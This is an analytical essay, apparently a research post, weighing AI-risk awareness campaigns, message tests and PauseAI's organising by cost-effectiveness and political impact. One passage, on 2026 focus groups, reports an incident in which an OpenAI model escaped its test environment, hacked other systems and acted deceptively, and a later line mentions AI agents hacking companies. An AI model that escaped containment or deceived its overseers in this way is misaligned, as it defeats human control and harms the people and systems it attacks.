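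Even the unadjusted viewing minutes are uncertain. In the comments under *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Miles replied that his grants came to only about $300,000. He also put total viewing as high as 143.7 million minutes, counting his appearances on another channel, Computerphile. His figures give about 5,750 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, 15 times the original estimate. But the grants leave out the value of his own time, which Abramovitch had meant to include. With Miles's viewing total and the original cost of $1 million, the result is about 1,720.

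Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips about AI risk on TikTok, also objected. Abramovitch had listed the clips at 18 minutes per dollar. Trazzi used better data on viewing time, counted only the four weeks that his grant covered, and got 389. Abramovitch insisted on counting all 13 weeks of work, and Trazzi got 160 when he included their cost. He described the 389 as quality-adjusted, but the 160 is minutes divided by dollars, with no adjustment for quality. Abramovitch rated the clips' quality at 0.1, while Trazzi rated it at 2.0 and then, after criticism, at 1.0. The adjusted figure is therefore 16 with Abramovitch's rating or 160 with Trazzi's revised one. At 16, the clips would be a worse buy than the Super Bowl advertisement.

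Better records exist for two long videos by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, puts the cost of the first at about $160,000, including staff time. That video dramatises *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and had 8.9 million views by December 2025. The second, about the misbehaviour of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, cost about $174,000 and had 2.7 million views. Each hour watched cost $0.11 for the first video and $0.39 for the second.

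All these figures can be converted into plain minutes per dollar, before anyone adjusts for quality:

| Broadcast | Minutes per dollar | Main weakness of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Super Bowl advertisement | 8 | Leaves out the cost of making it |
| Miles's videos | 32 to 479 | Depends on whose inputs one uses |
| Second 80,000 Hours video | 154 | One video |
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 160 | Disputed costs |
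| *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute short film | 228 | Counts only a $20,000 prize as the cost |
| The Observatory's media articles | 254 | Estimates readers from circulation |
| First 80,000 Hours video | 545 | An unusual hit |

Broadcasters who already have an audience thus seem to get attention much more cheaply than advertisers do. But these examples are mostly successes. A commenter pointed out that anyone judging YouTube videos as a strategy also has to count the channels that collapsed or never gained an audience. Luck also matters a great deal. The 80,000 Hours team expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for its first video. At 50,000 views, each view would have cost $3.20 instead of about two cents.

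### Minutes watched are not impact

One reader of the YouTube analysis compared viewer-minutes to the number of bednets a malaria charity hands out, which matters only as far as the nets prevent malaria. Abramovitch accepts that a donor is really trying to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government, and he treats minutes as an imperfect proxy for them.

The ranking depends on the measure used. Another commenter counted views, arguing that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first. By that measure, Trazzi's clips ranked first with 217 views per dollar, against 36 for 80,000 Hours and 7 for Miles. Abramovitch replied that nobody acts because of a one-minute video, and he plans to give books extra weight because reading takes more effort. But a short clip may be the first time a person hears of the danger, and watching it leads the app to show them more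 like it. Both sides may be right about different steps, with short clips suited to making people aware of the danger and long videos to getting them to believe it and act.

Messinger guesses that an hour spent watching 80,000 Hours' videos is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the charity's website. Adjusting for this raises the $0.11 figure to between $0.33 and $33. She writes that the team lacks good data on who is watching and whether the videos change what viewers do.

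In the discussion under *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, the Observatory's founder estimated that its media work had persuaded about 1.8 million people that AI is an existential risk, and that they had kept that view. He gave an average "persistent conversion rate" of 22%, meaning the share of people reached who were persuaded and stayed so. He thinks the audience figures behind the total may be too high.

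If the estimate is right, that is a large number of people for a small organisation, but less than 1% of American adults even if they all lived in the United States. At the same rate, the first 80,000 Hours video would have converted about 2 million people, if every view came from a different person. Neither effect would show up in the Observatory's polls of 300 people, which have a margin of error of about five points. A ten-point rise in awareness, like the one in 2026, means more than 25 million adults. That takes months of news coverage or a great many broadcasts.

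### From watching to acting

The clearest record of viewers acting comes from Siliconversations, a small YouTube channel. In 2025 it made a video devoted entirely to getting viewers to use a ControlAI tool to email their representatives about AI risk. The video had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. ControlAI also worked with Rational Animations, a much bigger channel, on a video that had about 1.4 million views and reportedly led to far fewer emails. Even 2,000 emails would have been only one for every 700 views.

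Trazzi, who drew attention to the comparison, thinks the request explains the difference. Siliconversations kept asking viewers to send emails, whereas the other video was about AI risk in general and included a link for those who wanted it. His explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the result for the collaboration comes from conversations with people at the two organisations. The audiences may also have differed. A small channel's regular viewers probably trust its presenter more than newcomers trust a popular animation they found through a recommendation.

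The number of emails is also larger than the number of people who sent them. ControlAI counted more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers from over 30,000 people, about five each. At that rate, 2,000 emails would come from around 400 people, or one for every 200 views. Still, the emails per view differed by a factor of at least 17, and only a very large difference in audience could account for all of that.

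Few viewers respond even to small requests. About 2% of views of each 80,000 Hours video brought a new subscriber. One of Trazzi's TikTok clips had 1.4 million views, about 217,000 of them to the end, and brought him 11,000 followers, or fewer than one per 100 views. Following an account takes less effort than writing to a politician, so Siliconversations' rate is remarkably high, and a donor should not expect the next video to match it.

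Awareness-raisers seem able to achieve more, with little extra effort, by making a clear request. If the first 80,000 Hours video had produced one email for every 700 views, it would have led to about 12,700 emails. The charity suggests things to do at the end of its videos, but Messinger writes that the team wants viewers to act and is not sure what to ask of them. People who do not know which policy would help can still ask worried viewers to tell politicians about their concern, as Siliconversations did.

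ControlAI's record gives a rough idea of what such emails achieve. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that the group has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain. It estimates that the British subscribers, who have sent over 10,000 emails, won the support of five to ten parliamentarians, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. At that rate, the Siliconversations video would have won over one or two. A video can therefore get some viewers to act without any prior organisation.

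The evidence on films and books is thinner. The documentary *The AI Doc* opened on March 27, 2026 and came out for home viewing on April 14, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc*. It directs viewers to a website, where 6,948 people had signed by early April, as Slashdot reported. That is more than three times the number of emails from the Siliconversations video, but the figure means little without a count of the film's audience, and signing takes even less effort than sending an email. For books, the closest evidence is the Harvard survey, which measured how a talk by one of the book's two writers affected people's beliefs, not what they did afterwards.

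Some effects take years to appear. Three people told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos, and he thinks people often need one to three years of contact with a set of ideas before they change careers. Counting emails would miss these recruits, and a single excellent researcher might be worth more than thousands of letters. But if these people reduce risk, they do so through their own research, not by pressuring politicians. A donor who funds videos to recruit researchers should look for audiences of talented students, while a donor who wants to change public opinion needs to reach ordinary voters.

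## Should campaigns talk about extinction or everyday harms?

Awareness-raisers can lead with AI dangers other than extinction, such as lost jobs or chatbots that befriend children, and hope that a worried public will press for rules that also make a catastrophe less likely. Pause campaigners have less freedom, because the danger they describe has to justify halting the development of frontier AI. A parent who fears chatbots may ask for an age limit, but a halt requires a much larger danger.

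The Future of Life Institute talks about both extinction and everyday harms. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, which The National (2026) describes as an $8 million advertising campaign. In one advert the narrator asks whether children will still grow up with the teachers, coaches and first dates "that shaped us", and says that machines cannot raise children. In *FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign* (2026), the institute promises to spend at least six figures in each target state, where politicians are considering laws on safety, privacy, jobs and healthcare. The institute lists this campaign among its projects alongside a statement against unsafe superintelligence.

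### The Seismic message test

The main evidence for leading with everyday harms comes from the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. Its study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 1,063 American adults on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. It tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

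Pollsters call this maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. The simplest score for a message is:

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

Each person saw 60 messages in all, so each of the 18 came up about 3.3 times per person and 3,500 times overall. A message that people picked as best in 40% of its showings and as worst in 15% would score 0.25. If everyone chose at random, every message would score about zero. Averaging the three messages on each theme gave this order:

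| Theme | Result | Who responded most |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | People aged 65 and over with adult children |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent | The same older people, and women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Mental health | More often chosen as least compelling | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Inequality | More often chosen as least compelling | People aged 25 to 34 |
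| Existential risk | Lowest average | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth |

Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups. But the scores only compare the messages with each other. People picked one best and one worst message in each question, so some theme had to come last, whether all 18 messages would get people to act or none would.

An average can also hide an enthusiastic minority. Extinction messages could rank last overall even if they persuaded 2% of people to join a campaign, which would give it millions of members. This matters most to pause campaigners, who rely on committed supporters.

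Three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner might say about extinction. One line about an AI therapist that "made me doubt what's even real anymore" lowered the average for the mental-health theme, which would otherwise have been zero. A badly written extinction message could have done the same to the extinction theme. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the theme mattered more than the style of the message.

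Style does seem to matter a good deal, though. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) tested five policy messages on British adults, who rated how persuasive they were from 0 to 100 while listening. The best messages named who was responsible, a tangible consequence and a remedy. Hopeful messages that named nobody did well in the moment but fared badly once people thought them over. The topics included copyright and safeguards for workers, so the results do not show whether messages about extinction can persuade as well as messages about jobs. But a call for a pause can easily follow the same pattern by naming the companies, the harm they might cause and what governments should do about it.

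### Why extinction might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. According to terror management theory, people defend themselves against reminders of their own death, so they may notice a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then dismiss it. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes a story about AI rapidly improving itself feel unrealistic. Finally, they engage more with information they can relate to their own lives (the self-reference effect), which is hard to do with an AI takeover because nobody has experienced one.

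The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from work on other subjects and did not test them for AI. Their own results fit the explanation about death poorly. The themes of weapons of mass destruction and children both did better than extinction, even though they also remind people of death. When focus groups discussed children, they kept bringing up the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots.

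The self-reference effect fits better. It also helps explain an awkward case, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which changed opinions about nuclear weapons by showing a nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and that millions of people still remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, a real AI incident could give people the reference point they have lacked.

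People may also have considered the risk of extinction and decided that other problems matter more. In a survey about the one-sentence CAIS statement of 2023, 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, reports that 36% of those who disagreed said other priorities were more important, and many of them mentioned climate change. Someone who was avoiding the thought of death might give the same reason.

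Even voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction rarely rank it among their top two issues. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25% thought so but did not list AI in their top two. So only about 7% of those who expected extinction (2 of the 27 points) listed AI in their top two, compared with 6% of all voters. The figures are rounded, but they suggest that persuading people of the danger does little by itself to make them prioritize AI. This poll is better evidence for Seismic's view than Seismic's psychological theories are.

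### Would the winning messages get people to act?

The Seismic test asked people which messages would move them, but such judgements predict poorly how persuasive messages actually are. In 151 comparisons between two messages in past research, the message that people judged more persuasive had the larger effect 58% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance.

Measuring how a message changes people's attitudes and intentions works much better. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, which draws on 317 studies, found that the messages that changed these most generally also changed behaviour most. Researchers can therefore learn a lot by showing different people different messages and comparing what they then intend to do, without waiting for anyone to write a letter. Seismic did not do this, so its ranking is a better guide to what people find relevant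 than to what they will act on.

Its focus groups raise another doubt about the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

Other research suggests that a campaigner can make that connection for them. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) pools experiments on more than 1,000 political videos. Those with a populist message about AI raised support for the Democrats more than videos on other topics did. In its example, the speaker says corporations will use AI to fire everyone and keep the profits. Blue Rose measured how people said they would vote, which is closer to action than a judgement about a message, but it did not compare messages about job losses with messages about extinction.

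Still, Siliconversations' viewers emailed politicians, which shows that some people will act on a warning about AI risk, even if that warning would probably come last in a forced choice.

### Does worry about jobs or children carry over?

Even if talking about everyday harms gets more people to act, it lowers existential risk only if those people support measures that reduce it. Trippenbach and colleagues hope public anger will push politicians to pass general measures, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for harm. Regulators could then use the same powers against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how air quality, biodiversity and energy security came together as "the environment". They admit that this is "not automatic" and that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

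Their evidence for the first step is a graph of Google searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement of May 2023 and the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November, then rose in August 2025 with news of a teenager's suicide. One tragedy seems to have interested more people in regulation than years of expert warnings did. But people who look up AI regulation after a suicide may well want only rules for chatbots.

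The best experiments on carry-over tested whether warnings about catastrophe affect concern about present harms, rather than the reverse. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 American and British participants. Some read headlines about catastrophic risks, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. On a five-point scale, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A ten-point version of the question gave weaker evidence of an increase. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophe throughout.

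Unlike the before-and-after tests of articles and videos, this study had a control group. Its results confirm that a message about extinction can change beliefs, though not by much. Campaigners who mainly care about jobs or bias also have little reason to fear that talk of extinction will crowd out their cause. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses the study to argue that one worry usually doesn't distract from another. But even if one worry doesn't weaken another, it may not strengthen it either, and Seismic's plan only works if fear for jobs or children leads people to support limits on dangerous systems.

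For milder policies such as penalties, campaigns may not need to turn concern about everyday harms into concern about extinction, because most people already support penalties for both everyday harms and rogue AI. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and found that 70% wanted major penalties for a company whose AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% wanted them for a company whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant. But penalties are imposed after the harm, and after extinction nobody would be left to impose them.

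It is harder to build support for a pause from everyday worries. When Blue Rose Research asked how the government should protect people from AI job losses, 54% chose creating good jobs and 17% chose direct income support. A government could do both while companies went on to build superintelligence. Opposition to data centres is a partial exception. People who block one because of noise or electricity bills also limit the computing power available for training, whatever they think about extinction, although the developer can often build in another town.

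### What changed in 2026

Seismic ran its test before the AI incidents of 2026 and before the latest rise in spontaneous awareness recorded in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys. A newer test suggests that real incidents have made catastrophic risks easier to talk about.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. Participants again rated a script as they heard it. The first-round script started with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, and then cited warnings about catastrophe from Elon Musk, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Anthropic head Dario Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second-round script replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which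 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and dangers that had seemed like conjecture in the first round now seemed plausible.

The Engagious findings support Seismic's advice to begin with present harms but contradict its more pessimistic claim that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk. The self-reference explanation would also predict these findings, since the incident gave people a concrete example. The evidence is only moderately strong, because focus groups are small and Engagious gives no scores. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber and admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain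 the results.

The script ended by calling for guardrails, including government testing, a "kill switch" and stronger controls on chip exports. In the first round, people supported these policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner can argue for guardrails without mentioning extinction. Engagious did not test a call for a pause, which most voters rank below guardrails. However, some conservative men feared that American rules would not bind China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement, so their worry about China could lead them towards a treaty.

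In *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a volunteer describes about five shifts of canvassing in New York for Alex Bores, a congressional candidate friendly to AI safety. About 90% of the voters the volunteer talked to stayed for the full conversation, which included phrases such as "we could lose control over it". The volunteer had canvassed for some 160 hours since 2020 and had never seen an issue get this response.

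A commenter objected that most people take "losing control" to mean what companies, governments and employers do with AI, and associate an AI takeover only with films. That is probably true of many voters, but the ambiguity also helps coalitions form. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders both endorsed a declaration whose priorities include "Keeping Humans In Charge". That phrase suits people worried about either danger, but a pause campaigner eventually has to say which one the pause is meant to address.

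### What organisers have learned

One former PauseAI staff member started with roughly Seismic's plan, expecting that people who joined for any reason would later come to worry about extinction, much as people who go vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. The organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. After about a year, the staff member decided that PauseAI should lead with extinction in everything it does.

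This is a single experience, and it concerns copyright, not jobs or children, the topics that did best in Seismic's test. Sharing a post in a large group is also a weak way to recruit anyone. But the failure counts against the assumption that anyone angry about AI might be recruited to campaign for a pause.

The staff member still used current events. When PauseAI protested against Google DeepMind for breaking safety commitments, the signs and speeches presented extinction as a major reason to care. The broken commitments gave journalists and passers-by something concrete, much as the Hugging Face incident did for the focus groups.

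PauseAI UK is more willing to start with harms other than extinction. It treats job losses and autonomous weapons as important in their own right and as a stepping stone to extinction, and places them all on one spectrum that the world moves along as AI gets more powerful. It has marched with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns on existing harms. But it presents itself as a movement about future AI, and believes this helps it grow faster than groups focused on present harms. It also relies on its name to keep its demand for a pause clear.

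About half of PauseAI Australia's recruits care more about other harms than about extinction. The group accepts them, but keeps extinction as its core message to politicians and journalists. If someone brings up data centres, its organisers try to stick to the facts and return to extinction. So a volunteer who joined over jobs can still add to the pressure for a pause, provided that the organisers decide what the group asks for.

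The New York canvasser warns that stopping AI completely now would cause a recession, which would split people who fear for their jobs from people who fear extinction. A campaign that had recruited people mainly by talking about jobs could then lose much of its support just as a pause became a real possibility. Organisers can reduce that risk by starting with whatever harm a person already cares about and explaining early on that the pause is meant to prevent extinction.

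## What organising people behind a pause achieves

Once a campaign has recruited people, it still has to get politicians to act differently because of them. Da Rui and Fournes explain why they think PauseAI can do this. Their argument has four premises:

1. Politicians who privately accept the danger do not act on it, because acting would cost them more than it gains them.
2. They act when they can see voters who care about the issue.
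3. Worried voters stay invisible unless someone organises them.
4. A campaign can organise enough of them before anyone builds superintelligence.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If persuaded politicians act without pressure from voters, briefing them is enough. If polls and news coverage already show politicians what voters think, raising awareness can supply that pressure. If organising takes 20 years, it may come too late.

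Da Rui and Fournes see PauseAI as one part of a larger effort. They draw on the American activist Bill Moyer, who argued that a movement stalls unless people fill four roles. Citizens make concern about the issue look normal, and da Rui and Fournes count science communicators and worried experts among them. Reformers work inside institutions, as ControlAI does when it briefs lawmakers. Rebels force the issue onto the agenda through defiance. Change agents organise ordinary people and gradually win over the majority. PauseAI wants this last role. It marches, as rebels do, but tries to look mainstream because it wants politicians to see how many ordinary voters care.

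If Moyer is right, pause campaigners and awareness-raisers need each other, and an extra dollar should go to whichever role has too few people. But da Rui and Fournes admit that his scheme is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and a donor cannot use it to work out which role is short of people.

### Do persuaded politicians act?

ControlAI offers a partial test of what organising people achieves, because it relies mainly on meetings with lawmakers. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) describes its meetings with British parliamentarians and members of the devolved legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025. The Guardian reported that by December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI attributes only five to ten of these supporters to emails from its subscribers, so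 briefings and other direct contact probably won most of the rest.

Other politicians have also taken public positions without a mass movement behind them, which shows that persuading politicians can lead to action. According to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026), more than 70 UK parliamentarians pressed the prime minister in September to support international safeguards on superintelligence. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

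Signing a statement is easy for a politician, though, and governments have been slower to act. In February 2026, after ControlAI had signed up its first hundred parliamentarians, PauseAI (2026) complained that the British government had passed no new AI safety legislation and had not even held a consultation. Da Rui and Fournes would blame a lack of pressure from voters. But the persuaded politicians may not have been the ones who decide. Backbench MPs cannot make a government introduce a bill, and members of the House of Lords never face an election, so even a larger bloc of voters could not reward or punish them.

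ControlAI's record is not enough to show which explanation is right. That would require comparing similar politicians, only some of whom hear from their voters, as political scientists have done on other issues.

### Do calls, letters and marches change votes?

Da Rui and Fournes base their answer on Tilly's four qualities. Worthiness means the participants seem respectable and serious, and unity means they all make the same demand. Numbers refers to how many people march, sign or write, and commitment refers to what they give up to do it. But Tilly was describing how movements present themselves, and politicians might see all four qualities and still not change their votes.

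The best evidence that contact from voters influences legislators comes from field experiments in American state legislatures. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan legislators would get phone calls from constituents in favour of an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. Bergan had earlier found a substantial effect from emails about an anti-smoking bill in New Hampshire.

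The legislators who got calls were chosen at random, so these results are much stronger evidence than a campaigner's impression. They also suggest that a campaign needs only a few callers in each district. But an anti-bullying bill is easy to support, whereas a vote for a pause would anger a rich industry and, in the eyes of many colleagues, help China. The legislators in the experiments were also about to vote on the bills, while no legislature has a pause treaty before it. The findings apply better to smaller measures on the way to a pause, such as an amendment or a reporting rule.

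The effect of marches is harder to measure, since people who live near a large march may already have agreed with the marchers. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing places where it rained on the day of a protest with places where it didn't. The Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009, and fewer people attended where it rained. Where it stayed dry, the movement was stronger afterwards, Republicans won more votes in the 2010 elections, and sitting members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each extra protester produced well over one extra Republican vote.

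This means that organisers can change both elections and votes in Congress by turning out more people. However, at least 440,000 people attended the Tea Party rallies, or about 0.14% of Americans. The same share of the British population would be nearly 100,000 people, about a hundred times the size of PauseAI's largest rally. The Tea Party could also work through the Republicans, whereas voters who fear AI have no party of their own.

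Even a huge march can fail to change a government's decision. In February 2003, police estimated that 750,000 people marched in London against war in Iraq, and the organisers claimed far more. Britain joined the invasion less than five weeks later. Tony Blair had strong reasons to go ahead, and a leader who believes AI will decide which country dominates the century would also have strong reasons to reject a pause.

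### Does concern have to be organised?

Politicians can also learn what voters think from a poll. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexico voters about a spending proposal and sent a random selection of legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wished, even though nobody had organised the voters.

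If this result holds for AI, broadcasters could persuade the public and leave pollsters to report the change. A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's post, from the French safety group CeSIA, argued similarly that surveys can impress legislators and candidates but matter less to officials who do not need votes.

But politicians may ignore polls. For *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021), Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 American legislators to look at a website showing their constituents' opinions. Only 11% did, and those who looked were no better at judging what their constituents thought. So somebody has to show politicians the poll, and a constituent who asks for a meeting is harder to ignore than a link to a website.

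Experience in Australia supports da Rui and Fournes. A PauseAI volunteer there met a politician's aide who said that no constituent had ever raised AI, although surveys showed that about four in five Australians were worried about its negative effects. Another volunteer, in Tasmania, was offered a meeting after sending a single letter. When a politician has heard from nobody about AI, the first few people to write may matter a great deal, and finding them takes far less organisation than filling a square with protesters.

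Da Rui and Fournes are therefore right that unorganised concern is easy to miss. They have less evidence that only a movement can reveal it, because a good poll delivered in person or ten letters from viewers of a video might also reveal it. A movement's main advantage is that an organiser can ask the same people to write again when a bill reaches a committee, or when lobbyists try to weaken it.

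### What PauseAI has done, and what it may have caused

Da Rui and Fournes report that PauseAI, which has groups in more than 15 countries, spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. About 200 people a month apply to volunteer. The German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and 152 professors signed its statement calling for red lines. A campaign about an AI summit in India involved 12 chapters and produced thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries.

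That is a lot of activity for the money. Its effects are harder to judge, because almost every account comes from PauseAI. The table separates the events from the effects that organisers suggest they had.

| Action | What happened | Effect the organisers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to Google DeepMind, August 2025 | More than 60 UK politicians signed | DeepMind gave the government's testers early access to its next major model |
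| Westminster Hall debate, December 2025 | MPs debated AI safety, some using PauseAI's notes | A stronger position when proposing amendments |
| European Parliament conference, February 2026 | Eight members attended | A leading member suggested stricter rules |
| London march, February 2026 | About 300 people marched | People worried about present harms came to support a pause |

The letter accused DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments when it released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, by the chapter's director, Joseph Miller, an article in TIME established that DeepMind had not let the UK's AI Security Institute test the model before release. A couple of months after the letter, DeepMind gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro.

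This is the most concrete change that followed anything PauseAI did. The letter may well have helped, since DeepMind had just embarrassed itself and had a reason not to do so again. But DeepMind could have planned the access anyway, and it faced pressure from press coverage as well as from the politicians who signed the letter. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* reports that PauseAI had also held a protest of about 60 people over the same model. The letter asked DeepMind to keep a promise it had already made, which is much easier than agreeing to a pause.

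PauseAI UK proposed the Westminster Hall debate, sent a memo to all MPs and drafted some of the speeches. When a critic in the comments asked what this had achieved, Miller named three MPs who he believed had used the notes. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled one of PauseAI's amendments to a cybersecurity bill and asked for its input on parliamentary questions. Miller also said that two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff had come to a documentary PauseAI screened in Parliament. Westminster Hall debates do not change the law, so the real gain was one MP willing to work with the group.

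Claims about the Brussels conference are weaker. Da Rui and Fournes write that it led Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, to suggest extending the Act's code of practice towards restricting development above certain levels of capability. Miller recalls him arguing for extending the code to AI used inside companies. Only the first proposal would be a step towards a conditional pause, because the second would leave companies free to keep building. Benifei could have made both, but he may have held these views before PauseAI invited him to speak.

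Da Rui and Fournes write that people who had come to the London march because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at an assembly afterwards. A participant disputed this, replying that people sat at tables of about eight, listed their worries and, as far as the participant could tell, did not change their minds. The organisers had also agreed beforehand that the march would demand a pause, so even if everyone at the assembly supported one, that would not show that the discussion had persuaded them.

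The marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. That was more than six months after the march but four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about superintelligence, so warnings from insiders are a more likely cause than the march.

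PauseAI's clearest successes in Parliament came from writing memos, drafting speeches and meeting individual MPs. In Moyer's scheme this is work for reformers, and ControlAI does it too. Miller's chapter had only about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who fairly reliably came to events, too few for MPs to see them as a bloc of voters. The record is good evidence that a few capable people can get results with few resources, but it is little evidence of what a large constituency would achieve, because PauseAI has not had one.

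The email campaigns came closer to showing large numbers of supporters. The French chapter's campaign on jobs produced an estimated 1,000 or more emails, simultaneous demonstrations in three cities and coverage in Le Monde. One video by a small YouTube channel produced twice as many emails, so organisers have no clear advantage in generating them.

### Can the movement grow fast enough?

Da Rui and Fournes expect PauseAI to grow through what they call recursive organising, in which each organiser trains others who then train more. They cite research by David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson showing that people are far more likely to join a movement if someone they trust already belongs to it. Centola's work suggests that trusted ties matter most when taking part is demanding or risky. About 80 people attended PauseAI's training conference in Brussels, and within weeks some of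 them had founded a Belgian chapter, which is consistent with recursive organising.

Yet some of PauseAI's most committed volunteers first learned of the danger through the media. A software developer commented on da Rui and Fournes's post that he had heard about the danger on podcasts and joined PauseAI after watching a video of a talk. He met other worried people for the first time at the Brussels conference, quit his job and began volunteering full time. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who became convinced of the danger as she read about AI. She put her degree on hold and helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned.

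These are only two people, but their stories suggest that the strategies complement each other. Broadcasts can bring in strangers, including people who will eventually give up a job or a degree. Organisers then give them company and something to do. Without that, the developer might have kept listening to podcasts without taking action.

Protest size is the best public measure of growth. Foot reports that two people attended PauseAI UK's first protest, in 2023. By early 2025, its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people, and about 300 marched in February 2026. Miller wrote that attendance had doubled roughly every seven months, and described a future in which a million people march through Westminster and the prime minister has to open talks on a global pause.

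The time this would take follows from the number of doublings:

months needed = 7 × log₂(1,000,000 / 300) = 7 × 11.7 = 82

Reaching a million marchers would therefore take almost twelve doublings, or nearly seven years, until the end of 2032. Many people who campaign for a pause expect superintelligence before then.

Attendance has grown somewhat faster since then. PauseAI drew about 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November 2026, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Doubling every seven months from 300 would have given about 710. If both counts are right, attendance doubled every five months, and at that rate a million people would march in early 2031.

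Small errors in the counts change this date by years. Miller calls the figure of 300 highly uncertain, and Pull the Plug, which organised the February march with PauseAI, estimated 500. If 500 people marched, attendance doubled only about every nine months and would reach a million in 2034. A participant writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) claimed to have marched with "thousands"; if so, attendance had fallen by November. Many of the February marchers came for Pull the Plug rather than PauseAI.

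The campaign's growth probably doesn't follow a smooth curve. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up within days in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and news of AI agents hacking companies. Miller told Foot that the group had grown steadily for three years until "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". PauseAI did not cause these events, but it gave people a group to join. If at least 20,000 signed up, at most one in 20 attended the November rally.

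Organisers' effort also matters. When the critic noted that a protest in February 2025 had been unusually small, Miller said he had been busy and had put far less work into it. He added that attendance always depends strongly on that work. This is some of the best evidence that a paid organiser makes a difference, although it comes from the organiser himself. He also said that the seven months should not be taken as a precise figure.

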